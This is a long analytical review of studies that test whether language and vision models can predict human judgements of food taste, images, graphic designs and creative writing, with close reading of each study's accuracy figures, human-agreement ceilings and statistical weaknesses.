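| Ensemble of Gemini and Bradley-Terry | .683 | .654 to .740 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .654 | .619 to .713 |
| Qwen 3.5 | .630 | .591 to .688 |
| Bradley-Terry model | .610 | .571 to .661 |
| Closeness to the animal product's measurements | .574 | .528 to .635 |

All of these are better than guessing, so a label and a photograph carry some information about how close an imitation is. The ensemble's lead suggests that the small model got information from the panel's ratings that Gemini lacked, although the intervals overlap.

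The scores in the table are probably slightly too high. Gemini's .654 comes from giving it ingredients and photographs, the best of the seven combinations of inputs that the team tried on the same pairs. It scored .607 with ingredients alone and .625 with ingredients, photographs and nutrition facts. When the team reran the best combination, Gemini scored .639.

The Bradley-Terry model scored .498 with nutrition figures alone, no better than chance. The nutrition rule succeeded on the Chicago data, but there it predicted liking, among other things, and never similarity. Extra fat and salt can make a nugget more enjoyable without making it more like chicken. The foods also differed, so the change of target may not fully explain the different results.

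Accuracy varied widely between categories. The ensemble scored .830 on milk, .833 on creamer and .800 on burgers, but .400 on yogurt and .333 on nuggets. Milk is the largest category, with 18 products and 153 pairs, and without it the ensemble's overall score would be about .65. The ensemble may have done well on milk because the label names the main plant, and oat, soy and coconut drinks taste very different. The low scores are less informative, because yogurt has only 15 pairs and the 95% intervals for both yogurt and nuggets include .50.

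### A model against one taster

The median panellist, as mentioned earlier, scored only .650. Two individual panellists agreed with each other even less often, on 54.7% of pairs, which is about what that score implies. If two people each match the panel's order 65% of the time, independently of one another, they are both right or both wrong in

$$0.65^2+0.35^2=0.545$$

of cases.

The tasters were rating similarity to meat or dairy, so personal likes and dislikes cannot directly account for their disagreement. Some of it may come from how people use a rating scale, since some tasters give everything higher numbers. But that would not affect their rank orders, which also agreed very little. People seem to differ in what they perceive, what they remember real bacon tasting like, or which aspects of it they think matter.

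The panel's average is still a fairly stable target. If we treat the Krippendorff's alpha of .077 as the reliability of a single taster, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of 50 tasters a reliability of about .81, close to the ceiling of .825.

The ensemble's .683 and the median panellist's .650 cover different pairs, so they can't be compared directly. The ensemble's score covers every pair in the category, but each person tasted only a few products from a category, so Thomas and colleagues could score panellists only on products from the same tasting block. On the pairs that panellists had rated, the ensemble scored .661, with a 95% interval of .604 to .716. That interval includes both the median panellist's score and the .685 achieved by a panel of three. The average of five panellists did better than the ensemble, at .725.

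Even on matched pairs, the panellist reported how similar the food seemed to her, while the model predicted the group's average. She might have done better if asked which product most people would find closer to the real thing. A tie therefore means that the model predicts the group's verdict about as well as one untrained person's own verdict does, not that reading a label is as informative as eating a burger.

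The model could still save money. Thomas and colleagues note that many small food companies rely on three to five untrained staff instead of a formal panel. The average of five of these tasters would probably be more accurate than the model, but staff have to make and eat every version first.

### Finding the best product in a category

A company that can afford to test only three of its ten prototypes may not need a full ranking, as long as the best one is among those three. Thomas and colleagues measured this as the share of categories in which a model's top three included the product the panel had rated most similar.

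The best result was .667, or 16 of the 24 categories, against .363 for a random ranking. Random rankings score this high because some categories are small. Three random picks include the best product 60% of the time in a category of five and 30% of the time in a category of ten. By a rough calculation, a random ranking would succeed in 16 categories only once or twice in a thousand attempts.

A variant of the Bradley-Terry model called hierarchical Bradley-Terry produced this result. It fits separate weights for broad groups such as meat, then pulls them towards the weights for all products together. Its accuracy over all pairs was only .613. The ensemble, which had the best accuracy over all pairs, placed the winner in its top three in 13 categories. A random ranking would do that about one time in twenty. Since the hierarchical model was the best of twelve predictors on this measure, its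 lead may partly be luck and could shrink on new products.

In a theoretical appendix, Thomas and colleagues work out how much a company could gain by testing only the candidates that a model ranks highest. If predicted and actual similarity both follow a normal distribution, the expected improvement over an average candidate, as a fraction of the mean, is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\,\rho\,\frac{\phi(t)}{1-\Phi(t)}$$

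Here $\sigma/\mu$ is the spread of the candidates relative to their mean, and $\rho$ is the correlation between prediction and reality. The last factor depends on how selective the company is and is about 2.06 if it keeps the top 5%. For burgers, the spread was .19 and the ensemble's correlation was .81, which gives an improvement of 32%.

Burgers were one of the model's best categories. For nuggets, the spread was .155 and the correlation was -.275, so the same formula predicts that the selected products would be about 9% worse than average. Both correlations come from only ten products and could easily change if more were tested. A company's own prototypes would also probably differ less from each other than rival brands do, which would reduce the gain.

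According to IFT, Sohum Patnaik, who worked on TasteBench, told an industry conference that such models might help earlier in development, before a company has to make every promising idea and test it with a panel. But Gemini's best score and the top-three result both relied on photographs of the finished food. Without photographs, Gemini scored at most .622, and the Bradley-Terry model scored .641 using ingredients and nutrition facts.

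### Whether the models remembered the products

All the products in TasteBench were on sale, and people had reviewed many of them online. A language model might identify a burger from its unusual list of ingredients and base its prediction on favourable reviews in its training data. This would be a legitimate way to predict a panel's rating of an existing product, but it would not help with a recipe that nobody has tasted, which is where developers most need predictions.

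Thomas and colleagues first removed brand names from the ingredient lists and searched Gemini's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the products. Gemini identified a specific product in 12.5% of pairs. It was slightly more accurate on those pairs, but so was the Bradley-Terry model, which does not use brand information. This suggests that those pairs were easier.

They then repeated the test with an added instruction to reason only from the food's composition and appearance. Mentions of brands fell from 10.8% to 1.7% of pairs, while accuracy hardly changed, from .639 to .634. NECTAR publishes the names of its top performers, but it announced the dairy winners in March 2026, after both language models were released, so the models are unlikely to have learned those winners in training.

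These checks make it unlikely that the models earned their scores by openly recalling brands. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a product's reputation could still influence the answer. A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer, and telling the model to ignore brands does not erase what it has read about them. Testing models on products that went on sale after the models were released would be more convincing. NECTAR expects to finish tasting another 134 products by the end of 2026.

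### What separates the models from the ceiling

On matched pairs, the ensemble scores .661, about halfway between guessing and the ceiling of .825. The ceiling already allows for disagreement between tasters, so that disagreement does not explain the remaining gap. Either the labels and photographs leave out something the tasters noticed, or the models fail to use some of the information they contain.

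There is some evidence for both explanations. Adding photographs to the ingredient list raised Gemini's accuracy from .607 to .654, as expected if missing details were limiting it, although a difference of that size could be chance. A photograph still shows little about juiciness or aftertaste. The Bradley-Terry model learned from only 215 foods, with 5 to 18 in each category, which is far too few to learn what makes a convincing sausage. Changing the encoder that turns an ingredient's molecules into numbers made no reliable difference.

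Even a model at the ceiling might not predict what people enjoy, because TasteBench's questions are about similarity to an animal product. The only test of liking against these panels is the earlier one, which used 85 pairs and models that are now two years old. The tasters also came from two large American cities. In the meat round, about half were 35 or younger and two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree. A panel of older people, or one in another country, might rank the same sausages differently.

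Testing people on the same task as the models would help to separate the two explanations. Thomas and colleagues have not yet established how well expert food scientists do when they have only the label and photograph. If the experts also scored about .66, the main limit would probably be the information in the label and photograph. If they scored .75, the models would be failing to use information that is there.

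## Studies of food in which nobody tasted anything

Feeding people is slow and expensive, so much of the data on food preferences comes from people who only saw a picture or read a description. In *Effects of Multisensory Environmental Cues on Food Craving, Healthy Food Preference*, for example, participants saw four pictures of food at once and chose the one they most wanted to eat. The researchers call this a preference task, and each choice resembles a preference pair with two extra options, but it records only which food the participant expected to like most.

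Food companies also collect what people write online. *Integrating Cutting-Edge Technologies in Food Sensory and Consumer Science*, a 2025 review, calls this essential for spotting trends, but warns that ambiguous wording makes it hard to tell what consumers tasted or how much they liked it. Many of these people have eaten the food, but a comment such as "looks amazing" may come from someone who has only seen a photograph.

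### How appearance shapes expected flavour

According to research that Ishraq and colleagues summarise, people associate red, pink and rounded shapes with sweetness, and green, yellow and angular shapes with sourness. Brain scans show that looking at pictures of food activates a region that processes taste, and that the activity differs with the taste of the food pictured.

Colour and other visual cues can also change how intense a food tastes to someone eating it. How much people expect to like a food is therefore partly connected to how much they like it when they taste it, and a model that predicts the first will probably do better than chance at predicting the second. But a picture doesn't show everything that determines taste. Ishraq and colleagues cite a study called SFOOD, which combined ordinary photographs with images that record many more wavelengths of light, and concluded that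 ordinary photographs alone are not enough to predict sweetness.

A picture can also make food more appealing for reasons unrelated to the food. *AI-generated food stimuli match real counterparts in perceived healthiness and calorie content* compared real pictures of foods such as grapes and vanilla ice cream with AI-generated ones. People were more willing to eat the food in the real pictures and found those pictures more realistic, but perceived healthiness and calorie content did not differ significantly. A reward model trained on willingness to eat could therefore learn to reward how realistic a picture looks.

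### What the FoodSense ratings contain

The FoodSense dataset is a large collection of people's expectations about food they saw in photographs but did not eat. Participants judged about eight photographs each, which produced 66,842 assessments of 2,987 photographs. They rated the likely taste, smell, texture and sound of the food, and added a word or two for each sense.

The four ratings overlap heavily. Across photographs, average taste and texture ratings correlate at .93. Given the reliability of .813 mentioned earlier, two separate groups' average taste ratings would correlate at only about .81, so a group's taste ratings predict its own texture ratings better than they predict another group's taste ratings. People probably form one impression of how appetising the food looks and use it to answer all four questions, as Ishraq and colleagues also suggest. A model trained to predict "texture"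 from this data may mostly learn whether the food looks good, which isn't enough to distinguish a crisp pie crust from a soggy one.

### Models that rate photographs

Ishraq and colleagues used the ratings to train FoodSense-VL, a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, which accepts images as well as text. They tested it on 438 photographs not used in training. Averaged over the four senses, its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at .372, compared with .246 for Qwen2.5-VL, the best of the other models in the main comparison, and .211 for the original Gemma. The team had converted the ratings to a five-point scale, and the results for taste alone show how differently the models used it. The last row is calculated from the human figures.

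| Who or what rated taste | Correlation with people's averages | Average rating | Spread of ratings (standard deviation) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's averages | – | 3.88 | 0.50 | – |
| FoodSense-VL | .398 | 3.88 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | .328 | 4.47 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | .312 | 4.29 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | .229 | 4.49 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .217 | 3.85 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
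| Food-LLaMA-11B | .075 | 3.82 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| The same 3.88 for every photograph | none | 3.88 | 0 | 0.50 |

LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL gave ratings about 0.4 to 0.6 points higher than people did. InternVL also gave nearly every photograph the same rating. In the examples Ishraq and colleagues print, it gave a toasted sandwich and a plate of steak and rice identical scores on all four senses.

A model whose ratings lie close together can still have a low average error, because people's average ratings lie close together too. For sound, InternVL was off by an average of 0.31 points, against 0.58 for FoodSense-VL, but its correlation with people's ratings was lower (.187 against .290). Ishraq and colleagues conclude that low average error can hide poor discrimination, and that correlation is a better measure.

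Their own figures support an even stronger conclusion. No model in the main comparison had a lower typical error on any of the four senses than you would get by giving every photograph the average human rating, which requires no information about the food. A model can also easily get close by accident. In one printed example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer for the sandwich describes a matcha dessert, presumably because someone mixed up the images, yet its taste rating of 4.2 is within 0.1 points of what people gave the sandwich.

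The model's correlation of .398 is about what one person looking at the photographs would achieve. With a single-rater reliability of .169, one viewer's taste ratings should correlate at about .37 with the average of 20 others, while a perfect predictor would reach about .90. The model is far below that maximum even though the raters had no more information about the food than it did. The food's actual flavour can't explain the gap, because it never influenced the ratings.

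The results for FoodSense-VL need checking, however. When Ishraq and colleagues compared two ways of training the model, they reported an average correlation of .297, not .372, for the same two-stage method. The model's error in the table is also inconsistent with its correlation, average and spread, which imply a typical error of about 0.55.

FoodSense-VL also generates explanations for its ratings, such as that a steak's dark colour suggests a robust, savoury flavour. Participants never gave such explanations. The team had another model write them from the photograph and the human ratings, and used a third to remove any that didn't match the photograph. They are therefore plausible justifications of a rating, but may not be people's actual reasons for it. Ishraq and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether people agree with the explanations.

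### Scoring choices against a map of ingredients

FoodSense recorded people's reactions to pictures, but Chen and Hayretci (2026), in *FLAVOURBENCH*, scored language models' culinary choices with a formula and did not ask people to judge the answers. Each of the 534 tasks lists a main ingredient and eight candidates, from which the model picks three. Some tasks call for substitutes, some call for good accompaniments, and others add limits, such as vegetarian ingredients with little processing.

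There are 56 ways to choose three candidates from eight. Before testing any model, Chen and Hayretci scored all 56 using Epicure, a map that describes each of 1,790 ingredients by 300 numbers, called an embedding. In the accompaniment tasks, 65% of a set's raw value $u$ depends on how well the three ingredients suit the main one, and 35% on how well they suit one another. The raw values are then stretched to run from 0 to 100 within each task:

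$$s=100\times\frac{u-u_{\min}}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}$$

If the raw values run from 0.30 to 0.70, a set at 0.60 scores 75 and a set at 0.30 scores 0. A set that scores 0 could still make a good dinner. In one accompaniment task, parsnip, cipollini onion and porcini mushroom scored 92, while parsnip, pickled onion and peppadew pepper scored 0. A diner who likes sharp food might well prefer the second set.

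Chen and Hayretci tested 27 models. Grok 4.6 scored highest, with 65.1, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 65.0, and Cohere's Command R+ scored lowest, with 47.9. Random picks would score about 31, so the best score is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement with the map. Small differences mean little, since only 101 of the 351 pairwise comparisons were statistically significant.

### How the map places ingredients

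Epicure's numbers come mostly from which ingredients appear in the same recipes. Radzikowski and Chen (2026), in *Epicure*, built three public versions from 4.14 million recipes, over half of them in English and more than a third in Chinese. They first measured how much more often two ingredients appear together than chance would predict:

$$\text{NPMI}(a,b)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}}{-\ln p(a,b)}$$

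Here $p(a)$ is the share of recipes that contain ingredient $a$, and $p(a,b)$ is the share that contain both $a$ and $b$. Suppose miso and dashi each appear in 1% of recipes, and both appear in 0.2%. By chance, both would appear in 0.01% of recipes. They appear together 20 times that often, which gives a value of 0.48. The value is 0 for ingredients that appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for ingredients that always appear together.

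Radzikowski and Chen linked all pairs of ingredients with a positive value. In the version called Cooc, a program took random walks from ingredient to ingredient along these links, and training gave similar numbers to ingredients that came up close together on the walks. In the Chem version, the walks passed through flavour compounds that ingredients share, and the Core version mixed both kinds of walk. Only 523 ingredients had direct links to compounds.

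Recipes contain indirect evidence from tasting, because cooks tend to repeat combinations that people enjoyed. But cooks also choose ingredients because they are cheap, local or traditional. The FlavourBench tasks leave out quantities and cooking methods.

In an earlier paper with the same main title, Radzikowski and Chen (2026) tested how well a similar map captured basic tastes. They used FlavorGraph, an older set of ingredient embeddings, and had a language model label each ingredient as more or less sweet, salty and so on. They caution against treating these labels as "measured sensory or chemical ground truth", so they also compared the map with laboratory data. An ingredient's position on the map's sweetness scale had a rank correlation of .41 with its sugar content, and the correlation between its position on the saltiness scale and its sodium content was .29. FlavorGraph's chemical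 data did not include sucrose or sodium, so this information must have come from which ingredients appear together in recipes. Recipes can therefore give a map some information about taste, but with a correlation of .29, the map misses most of what determines how salty something is.

### What agreement with the map proves

Chen and Hayretci state that the score measures agreement with their Epicure map, "not universal human taste". They could not recover the training run that produced the map, and it is not known to match any of the three published versions. Josef Chen also co-wrote the Epicure papers, so the benchmark is not an independent test of the map.

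To see how much the choice of map mattered, the two researchers rescored the models' answers with Cooc, Core and Chem. The best set under each of these maps matched the original map's best set in only 27.7% to 38.4% of tasks. That is much better than chance, but part of the agreement arises because tasks with dietary and processing limits allow few sets. So in most tasks the correct answer depends on which map the researchers chose, even though all four draw on recipes or food chemistry.

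The models' overall ranking changed much less, with rank correlations of .90 to .96 between the original and the alternatives, because the maps agree more about which sets are roughly good and averaging over 534 tasks reduces the effect of their disagreements. FlavourBench is therefore decent evidence of which models know the most about conventional combinations of ingredients, but much weaker evidence of which three ingredients to choose for a meal.

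The benchmark test closest to real cooking uses substitutions that users mentioned in comments on online recipes. In the three public maps, the substitute a user mentioned was closer to the original ingredient than about 80% of the other ingredients in the same food group, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the recipes behind this test were also used to build Epicure. A comment about swapping sour cream for yogurt shows that someone thought the swap was reasonable, but the test did not measure how the dish turned out.

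Chen and Hayretci also used the map to train a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the highest-scoring answers to 270 tasks. They trained a control model on the same questions and answers, shuffled so that no question was paired with its best answer. The control could learn how to format its answers but not which ingredients score well on the map. On 84 tasks with new main ingredients, the first model scored 44.2 and the control 30.9, a gain of 13.3 points (95% interval 6.5 to 20.3). The gain on the 534 benchmark tasks was 11.7 points.

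The control scored about as well as random picking does on the whole benchmark, so the trained model evidently learned something about the map that carried over to new ingredients. The researchers don't claim that the model's choices would make better food. If the map is wrong about an ingredient, training on its scores teaches the model the same mistake, and training further to raise the score risks over-optimisation.

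### Asking a language model to play the taster

In *The Potential Use of ChatGPT as a Sensory Evaluator of Chocolate Brownies*, Torrico (2025) gave ChatGPT 3.5 fifteen brownie formulas and told it to act as an experienced taster. Five formulas varied the proportions of ordinary ingredients, five used common replacements such as olive oil, and five used mostly unusual ones.

ChatGPT gave every brownie formula between 8.5 and 9.5 out of 10. The ordinary formulas averaged 9.4 and the unusual ones 8.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. One formula replaced all the sugar with citric acid, which made up a fifth of the mixture, several times the concentration in lemon juice. It scored 9.5, the same as the standard brownie. Another formula, with citric acid, fish oil and worm meal, scored 8.5.

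Nobody baked the brownies and no human panel rated them, so the study can't show how closely ChatGPT matches real tasters. But the model's scores were useless for screening these formulas, because they didn't rule out the citric acid brownie, which a developer would want to reject without baking it.

The method probably contributed to the high scores. Torrico first asked ChatGPT to describe the taste without mentioning the ingredients, then asked it to score the brownie from that description in a second question that left out the formula. If the first answer described a brownie full of citric acid as rich and fudgy with a bright tang, 9.5 was a reasonable score for that description. Torrico also suggests that the scores were high because books, websites and social media mostly describe food favourably. ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, and current models might reject some of these brownies.

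Asking models to compare foods instead of scoring them would remove part of the problem. A model that scores everything highly must still pick one when asked to compare two brownies, which is how the blind-tasting studies tested language models. But its choice may be wrong, and only people who eat both brownies can check it.

A simulated panel may also lack the variety of a real one. Torrico cites a study of which colours and shapes ChatGPT associates with different tastes. ChatGPT's answers followed human patterns but lacked the variability found among people. A company relying on such a panel could miss distinct groups of customers that a real tasting would reveal.

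A simulated taster could still be useful. Torrico told the University of Illinois that panels take time to coordinate, and that some experimental ingredients aren't food-grade, so people can't taste them. He proposes using language models to screen ideas before a human panel meets, but first he wants someone to bake his formulas and compare ChatGPT's descriptions with those of trained tasters.

### Where expected liking is the right target

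People often have to choose food before they can taste it. Someone ordering from an unfamiliar restaurant chooses from a menu and perhaps some photographs, so the order depends on how much they expect to like each dish. Language models predicted this fairly well in the menu test in *What can large language models do for sustainable food?*. A recipe website could use a model like FoodSense-VL to choose which of several photographs of a dish to show, though the model would need to distinguish between photographs better than the current one does.

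Market researchers also study expectations when they ask people whether they would buy a product that doesn't exist yet. PPC Land's *LLMs achieve 90% accuracy in replicating consumer purchase intent* reports that researchers from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to simulate the respondents to 57 surveys about personal care products, which had 9,300 human responses. The 90% means that the models' correlation with the human answers reached 90% of the level that people achieve when they take the same survey twice, not that the models predicted 90% of purchases correctly. The human respondents hadn't used the products either, because the surveys asked about product ideas. The result is encouraging for predicting what people say they would buy, but it doesn't show whether they will buy it again.

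Other proposed uses need information that expectations don't provide. Ishraq and colleagues suggest that models like theirs could help clinics that serve texture-modified diets to patients who have trouble chewing or swallowing. These patients need to know whether the food is actually soft. They can't learn that from a rating of how good the texture looks, and a wrong prediction could put them at risk of choking.

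The most appetising photograph may not be the best choice, even for a restaurant. Ishraq and colleagues cite research showing that people can be less satisfied when food doesn't match the expectations its picture created. A flattering photograph could therefore bring in more first orders but fewer repeat orders, and the restaurant would have to track both to know whether the photograph had helped.

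## Studies of images, design and writing, where the model receives the work itself

A reward model receives the whole picture, poster or story. So if it predicts people's choices badly, the likely causes are disagreement among the judges, biases in the data or the model, and a network too weak to use its input. FoodSense-VL's poor predictions were an early sign that these causes matter, but researchers have far more data on other images, and some on design and writing.

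### Where the choices between images come from

Most image preference data consists of choices between pictures that generators made from the same written prompt. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compares the early datasets. The first Human Preference Dataset recorded 25,000 choices by users of the chat platform Discord, each picking a favourite from several images. Pick-a-Pic collected 584,000 choices from people using a web application, and ImageReward paid annotators for 137,000 comparisons. Volunteers are cheap, but what they contribute is hard to control. In Pick-a-Pic, more than a third of the comparisons came from prompts that appeared over 50 times each, although those prompts made up less than 5% of the different prompts.

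Wu and colleagues hired 57 contractors for their own dataset, HPD v2, and gathered 798,000 choices between images from nine generators and some real photographs. They describe the contractors as average people without special training in art. They also had ChatGPT rewrite many of the prompts, because users of image generators tend to add the same few style words. For example, about 15% of the prompts in their main source named one artist, Greg Rutkowski.

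The annotators weighed how attractive each picture was against how well it matched the prompt, so they could prefer a dull picture of the right animal to a lovely picture of the wrong one. The reward model therefore receives the prompt along with the picture.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a later dataset, HPDv3, with 1.17 million comparisons. It adds images from newer generators, high-quality photographs and the selections of Midjourney users. Between 9 and 19 people judged each new pair, except for the Midjourney selections. To qualify, an annotator had to match the answers of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. This test excludes careless workers, but also careful people who don't share the artists' taste, so agreement among those who passed is weak evidence of how far the public agrees.

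### How well models predict choices between images

HPSv3, the reward model that Ma and colleagues trained, uses the vision-language model Qwen2-VL to process the picture and prompt, and a small added network to produce the score. They compared its pairwise accuracy with that of older models on four sets of test pairs:

| Reward model | ImageReward pairs | Pick-a-Pic pairs | HPD v2 pairs | HPDv3 pairs |
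|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| HPS v2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |

The best comparison with human annotators is on HPD v2, where ten people ranked each group of test images. Wu and colleagues report that two annotators agreed on 78.1% of image pairs, and that a single annotator agreed with the averaged ranking on 85.0%. HPSv3 therefore predicts these choices about as well as a single annotator does. The 85.0% would slightly overstate human agreement if the average included each annotator's own ranking.

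Human performance on HPDv3 is much less clear. Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 76.5% among the annotators, close to the model's 76.9%. But convergence can't be the rate at which two people agree, because they also report a convergence of 59.9% for HPD v2, where two annotators agreed 78.1% of the time. Elsewhere they write that every decision had to meet a 90% agreement threshold. If that applied to the test pairs, individual annotators would match the majority at least 90% of the time and the model would be well behind them. There is also some doubt about what the annotators were asked, because two sample records describe them as identifying which image was synthetic rather than choosing the one they preferred.

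Better networks account for much of the progress on images. Ma and colleagues trained three networks on the same data. Accuracy on HPDv3 was 63.5% with CLIP, the older image-and-text model behind HPS v2, 66.3% with a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, and 76.9% with a 7-billion-parameter version. Because the pictures and human choices were the same in each case, at least ten points of the smaller models' shortfall came from the networks, not from human disagreement. The training data mattered too, since the largest network scored only 66.6% when trained on HPD v2 alone. Giving each picture a spread as well as an average score, so that the model could represent uncertainty, added only 0.6 points.

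Reward models are more reliable for comparing image generators than for comparing two individual pictures, because their errors can average out over many pictures from each generator. HPSv3's ranking of generators had a rank correlation of .94 with people's ranking, and even HPS v2's reached .87.

But systematic biases don't average out. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine public reward models on inpainting (filling in a missing part of a picture). HPS v2 tended to favour bright lighting, vivid colours and complex, detailed compositions, while PickScore tended to favour the opposite. Both models learned from hundreds of thousands of human choices, so the difference must come from whose choices they were, which images people compared, or how the developers trained the models. Similarly, a popular open-source model for scoring beauty strongly favoured oil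 paintings, so Ma and colleagues retrained it before using it to select photographs.

### What ten designers agreed on

Wu and colleagues' annotators were not experts, so a model that predicts their choices might still be a poor judge of professional work. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from ten professional designers with 4 to 10 years of experience. The designers compared posters, logos, invitations and similar work by four current image generators, without knowing which generator had made each design.

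Zhu and colleagues divided the designers into two groups of five. One group judged overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and the craft of the typography. The other judged overall preference and, as three separate criteria, whether the colours, layout and text followed the client's brief. Each of the nine criteria had its own set of 80 briefs. For each brief, a designer ranked four designs by comparing them two at a time.

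Before training a model on such rankings, it is worth checking that they aren't random, because a file of random rankings would look much the same. Zhu and colleagues used three tests. The first, Kendall's $\tau$, measures how similarly two people rank the same items. Four designs form six pairs, so if two designers order $C$ pairs the same way and $D$ pairs in opposite ways,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{6}$$

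Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. Two designers who agree on four pairs and disagree on two have a $\tau$ of 0.33. The share of pairs they agree on is $(1+\tau)/2$, which is easier to compare with the other figures in this field.

The second test measures the size of the majority on each pair. Five votes can't divide evenly, so random voting would produce an average majority of about 69%. The designers' majorities averaged 72% to 77%, depending on the criterion. The third test counts Condorcet cycles among the majority preferences. Random rankings would produce at least one cycle in about 21% of briefs, while the designers' rankings did in 6% to 15%.

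All nine criteria passed the check, but agreement was still low. Zhu and colleagues ran the same calculations on three older datasets, drawing five people and four items at a time. Converting their results into the share of pairs on which two people agree gives:

| What people ranked | Two people agree on |
|---|---|
| Designs, by whether the text was right | 61% of pairs |
| Designs, by whether the layout was right | 59% |
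| Designs, by overall preference (both groups) | 58% |
| Designs, by whether the colours were right | 57% |
| Designs, by mood | 57% |
| Designs, by visual hierarchy | 56% |
| Designs, by typographic craft | 56% |
| Designs, by colour harmony | 55% |
| Popular films | 61% |
| Kinds of sushi | 57% |
| HPD v2 images from the four best generators | 65% |

The designers agreed most about whether the required text was there and correctly spelled, which they could check against the brief, and least about whether the colours went well together. This is similar to the difference between perceiving that coffee is bitter and liking it. One exception is that they agreed no more about whether the colours were right than about mood. Different designers judged the two sets of criteria, so some of the difference in agreement may be due to who was in each group.

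The low rate of cycles does not rule out factions with incompatible tastes among the designers, although Zhu and colleagues concluded from it that there were none. If three designers share one ranking and the other two have exactly the reverse, the majority follows the first three on every pair, so there is never a cycle even though the panel is completely divided. Cycles require at least three different rankings. A model with one pooled score could therefore still be averaging two groups with opposing tastes.

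Some evidence points to stable individual differences. In the group that judged mood and colour harmony, the pair that disagreed most on each of the five criteria always included the same designer. She may have unusual taste, or she may have been less careful than the others, and only repeat rankings could show which.

### Whether models can predict the designers

Zhu and colleagues first tested nine existing models, which agreed with the majority of the five designers on 49.9% to 54.3% of pairs. The best was an updated version of HPS v2. Its score might be low because designers' taste differs from that of the ordinary annotators it learned from. But it might also be low because the model learned mostly from pictures, not posters or logos, and from images made by older generators. Isolating the effect of expertise would require designers and lay people to rank the same designs.

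Six of the nine were general vision-language models, which the researchers asked to choose between two images. When the researchers swapped the images and asked again, these models chose the same position on 44% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model. Such answers contain no information about the designs, so the researchers counted them as half right. On the remaining pairs, the models agreed with the designers 55% to 66% of the time. Much of the failure therefore came from position bias rather than a lack of judgement. All six were open models with at most about 33 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models might do better.

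Training on the designers' own rankings raised accuracy to 61.1%. Zhu and colleagues compare this with a ceiling of 74.1% for a single designer. But they calculated that ceiling by checking each designer against a majority that included that designer's own vote. People voting at random would score about 69% by this method.

The corrected figure can be worked out from how the votes divided. All five designers agreed on 17.3% of pairs, four agreed on 36.1%, and the vote was three to two on 46.6%. Compare a designer with only the other four. If all five agreed, she always matches them. If the vote was four to one, she matches them in four cases out of five. If it was three to two, the others are tied when she is one of the three, which counts as half, and they outvote her when she is one of the two. Her average score is therefore

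$$0.173\times 1+0.361\times 0.8+0.466\times 0.3=0.60$$

Random voters would score 50% by this method, as they should. The trained model scores 61.1%, so it predicts designers' votes about as well as one designer predicts her colleagues' votes.

A model could in principle do better than one designer. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a model would score 76.7% if it were always right when at least four designers agreed and guessed on the rest. The trained model scores well below that. It was right on 65.3% of the unanimous pairs and 60.2% of the three-to-two pairs, but a model that had learned what designers have in common should do much better on the unanimous pairs than on the three-to-two pairs. Part of its success may come from learning which of the four generators the designers usually prefer, which would not help it judge designs from a fifth generator.

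### Creative writing with the errors removed

Reward models score up to 95% on older benchmarks of chatbot answers, where the worse answer often contains a mistake. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how well such models judge writing without such mistakes. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts in response to prompts in 51 categories, from poems and fairy tales to eulogies and meeting minutes. The team removed texts with factual errors, serious grammatical errors or obvious departures from the prompt.

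Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3. A text earned 3 if it was original and good enough to publish, and 2 if it was competent but predictable. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least a point, so the benchmark leaves out the closest calls. The team also tried to match the texts for length, but they matched only loosely. The preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones.

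The labels are closer to a critic's judgement than to an ordinary reader's liking, because original writing scores higher on the scale. Someone who reads romances for their familiar plots might prefer the text that scored 2. LitBench, another writing benchmark, uses Reddit upvotes, which come from ordinary readers. Ying and colleagues object that upvotes also depend on a story's popularity and posting time. The two benchmarks therefore measure different kinds of success, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

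Ying and colleagues tested two types of reward model. Sequence classifiers, the standard type, read a text and output a number. Generative reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Reward model | Type | English pairs | Chinese pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | classifier | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | classifier | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | classifier | 53.1% | 52.0% |
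| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | classifier | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The paper's summary compares an average of 52.7% for classifiers with 81.8% for generative models, but the second figure is one model's result in one language. The three generative models average 67.0% in English and 62.1% in Chinese. One classifier, RM-Mistral, did as well in English as the larger DeepSeek model, and well above chance. Another classifier, AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics, so its failure with fiction is unsurprising.

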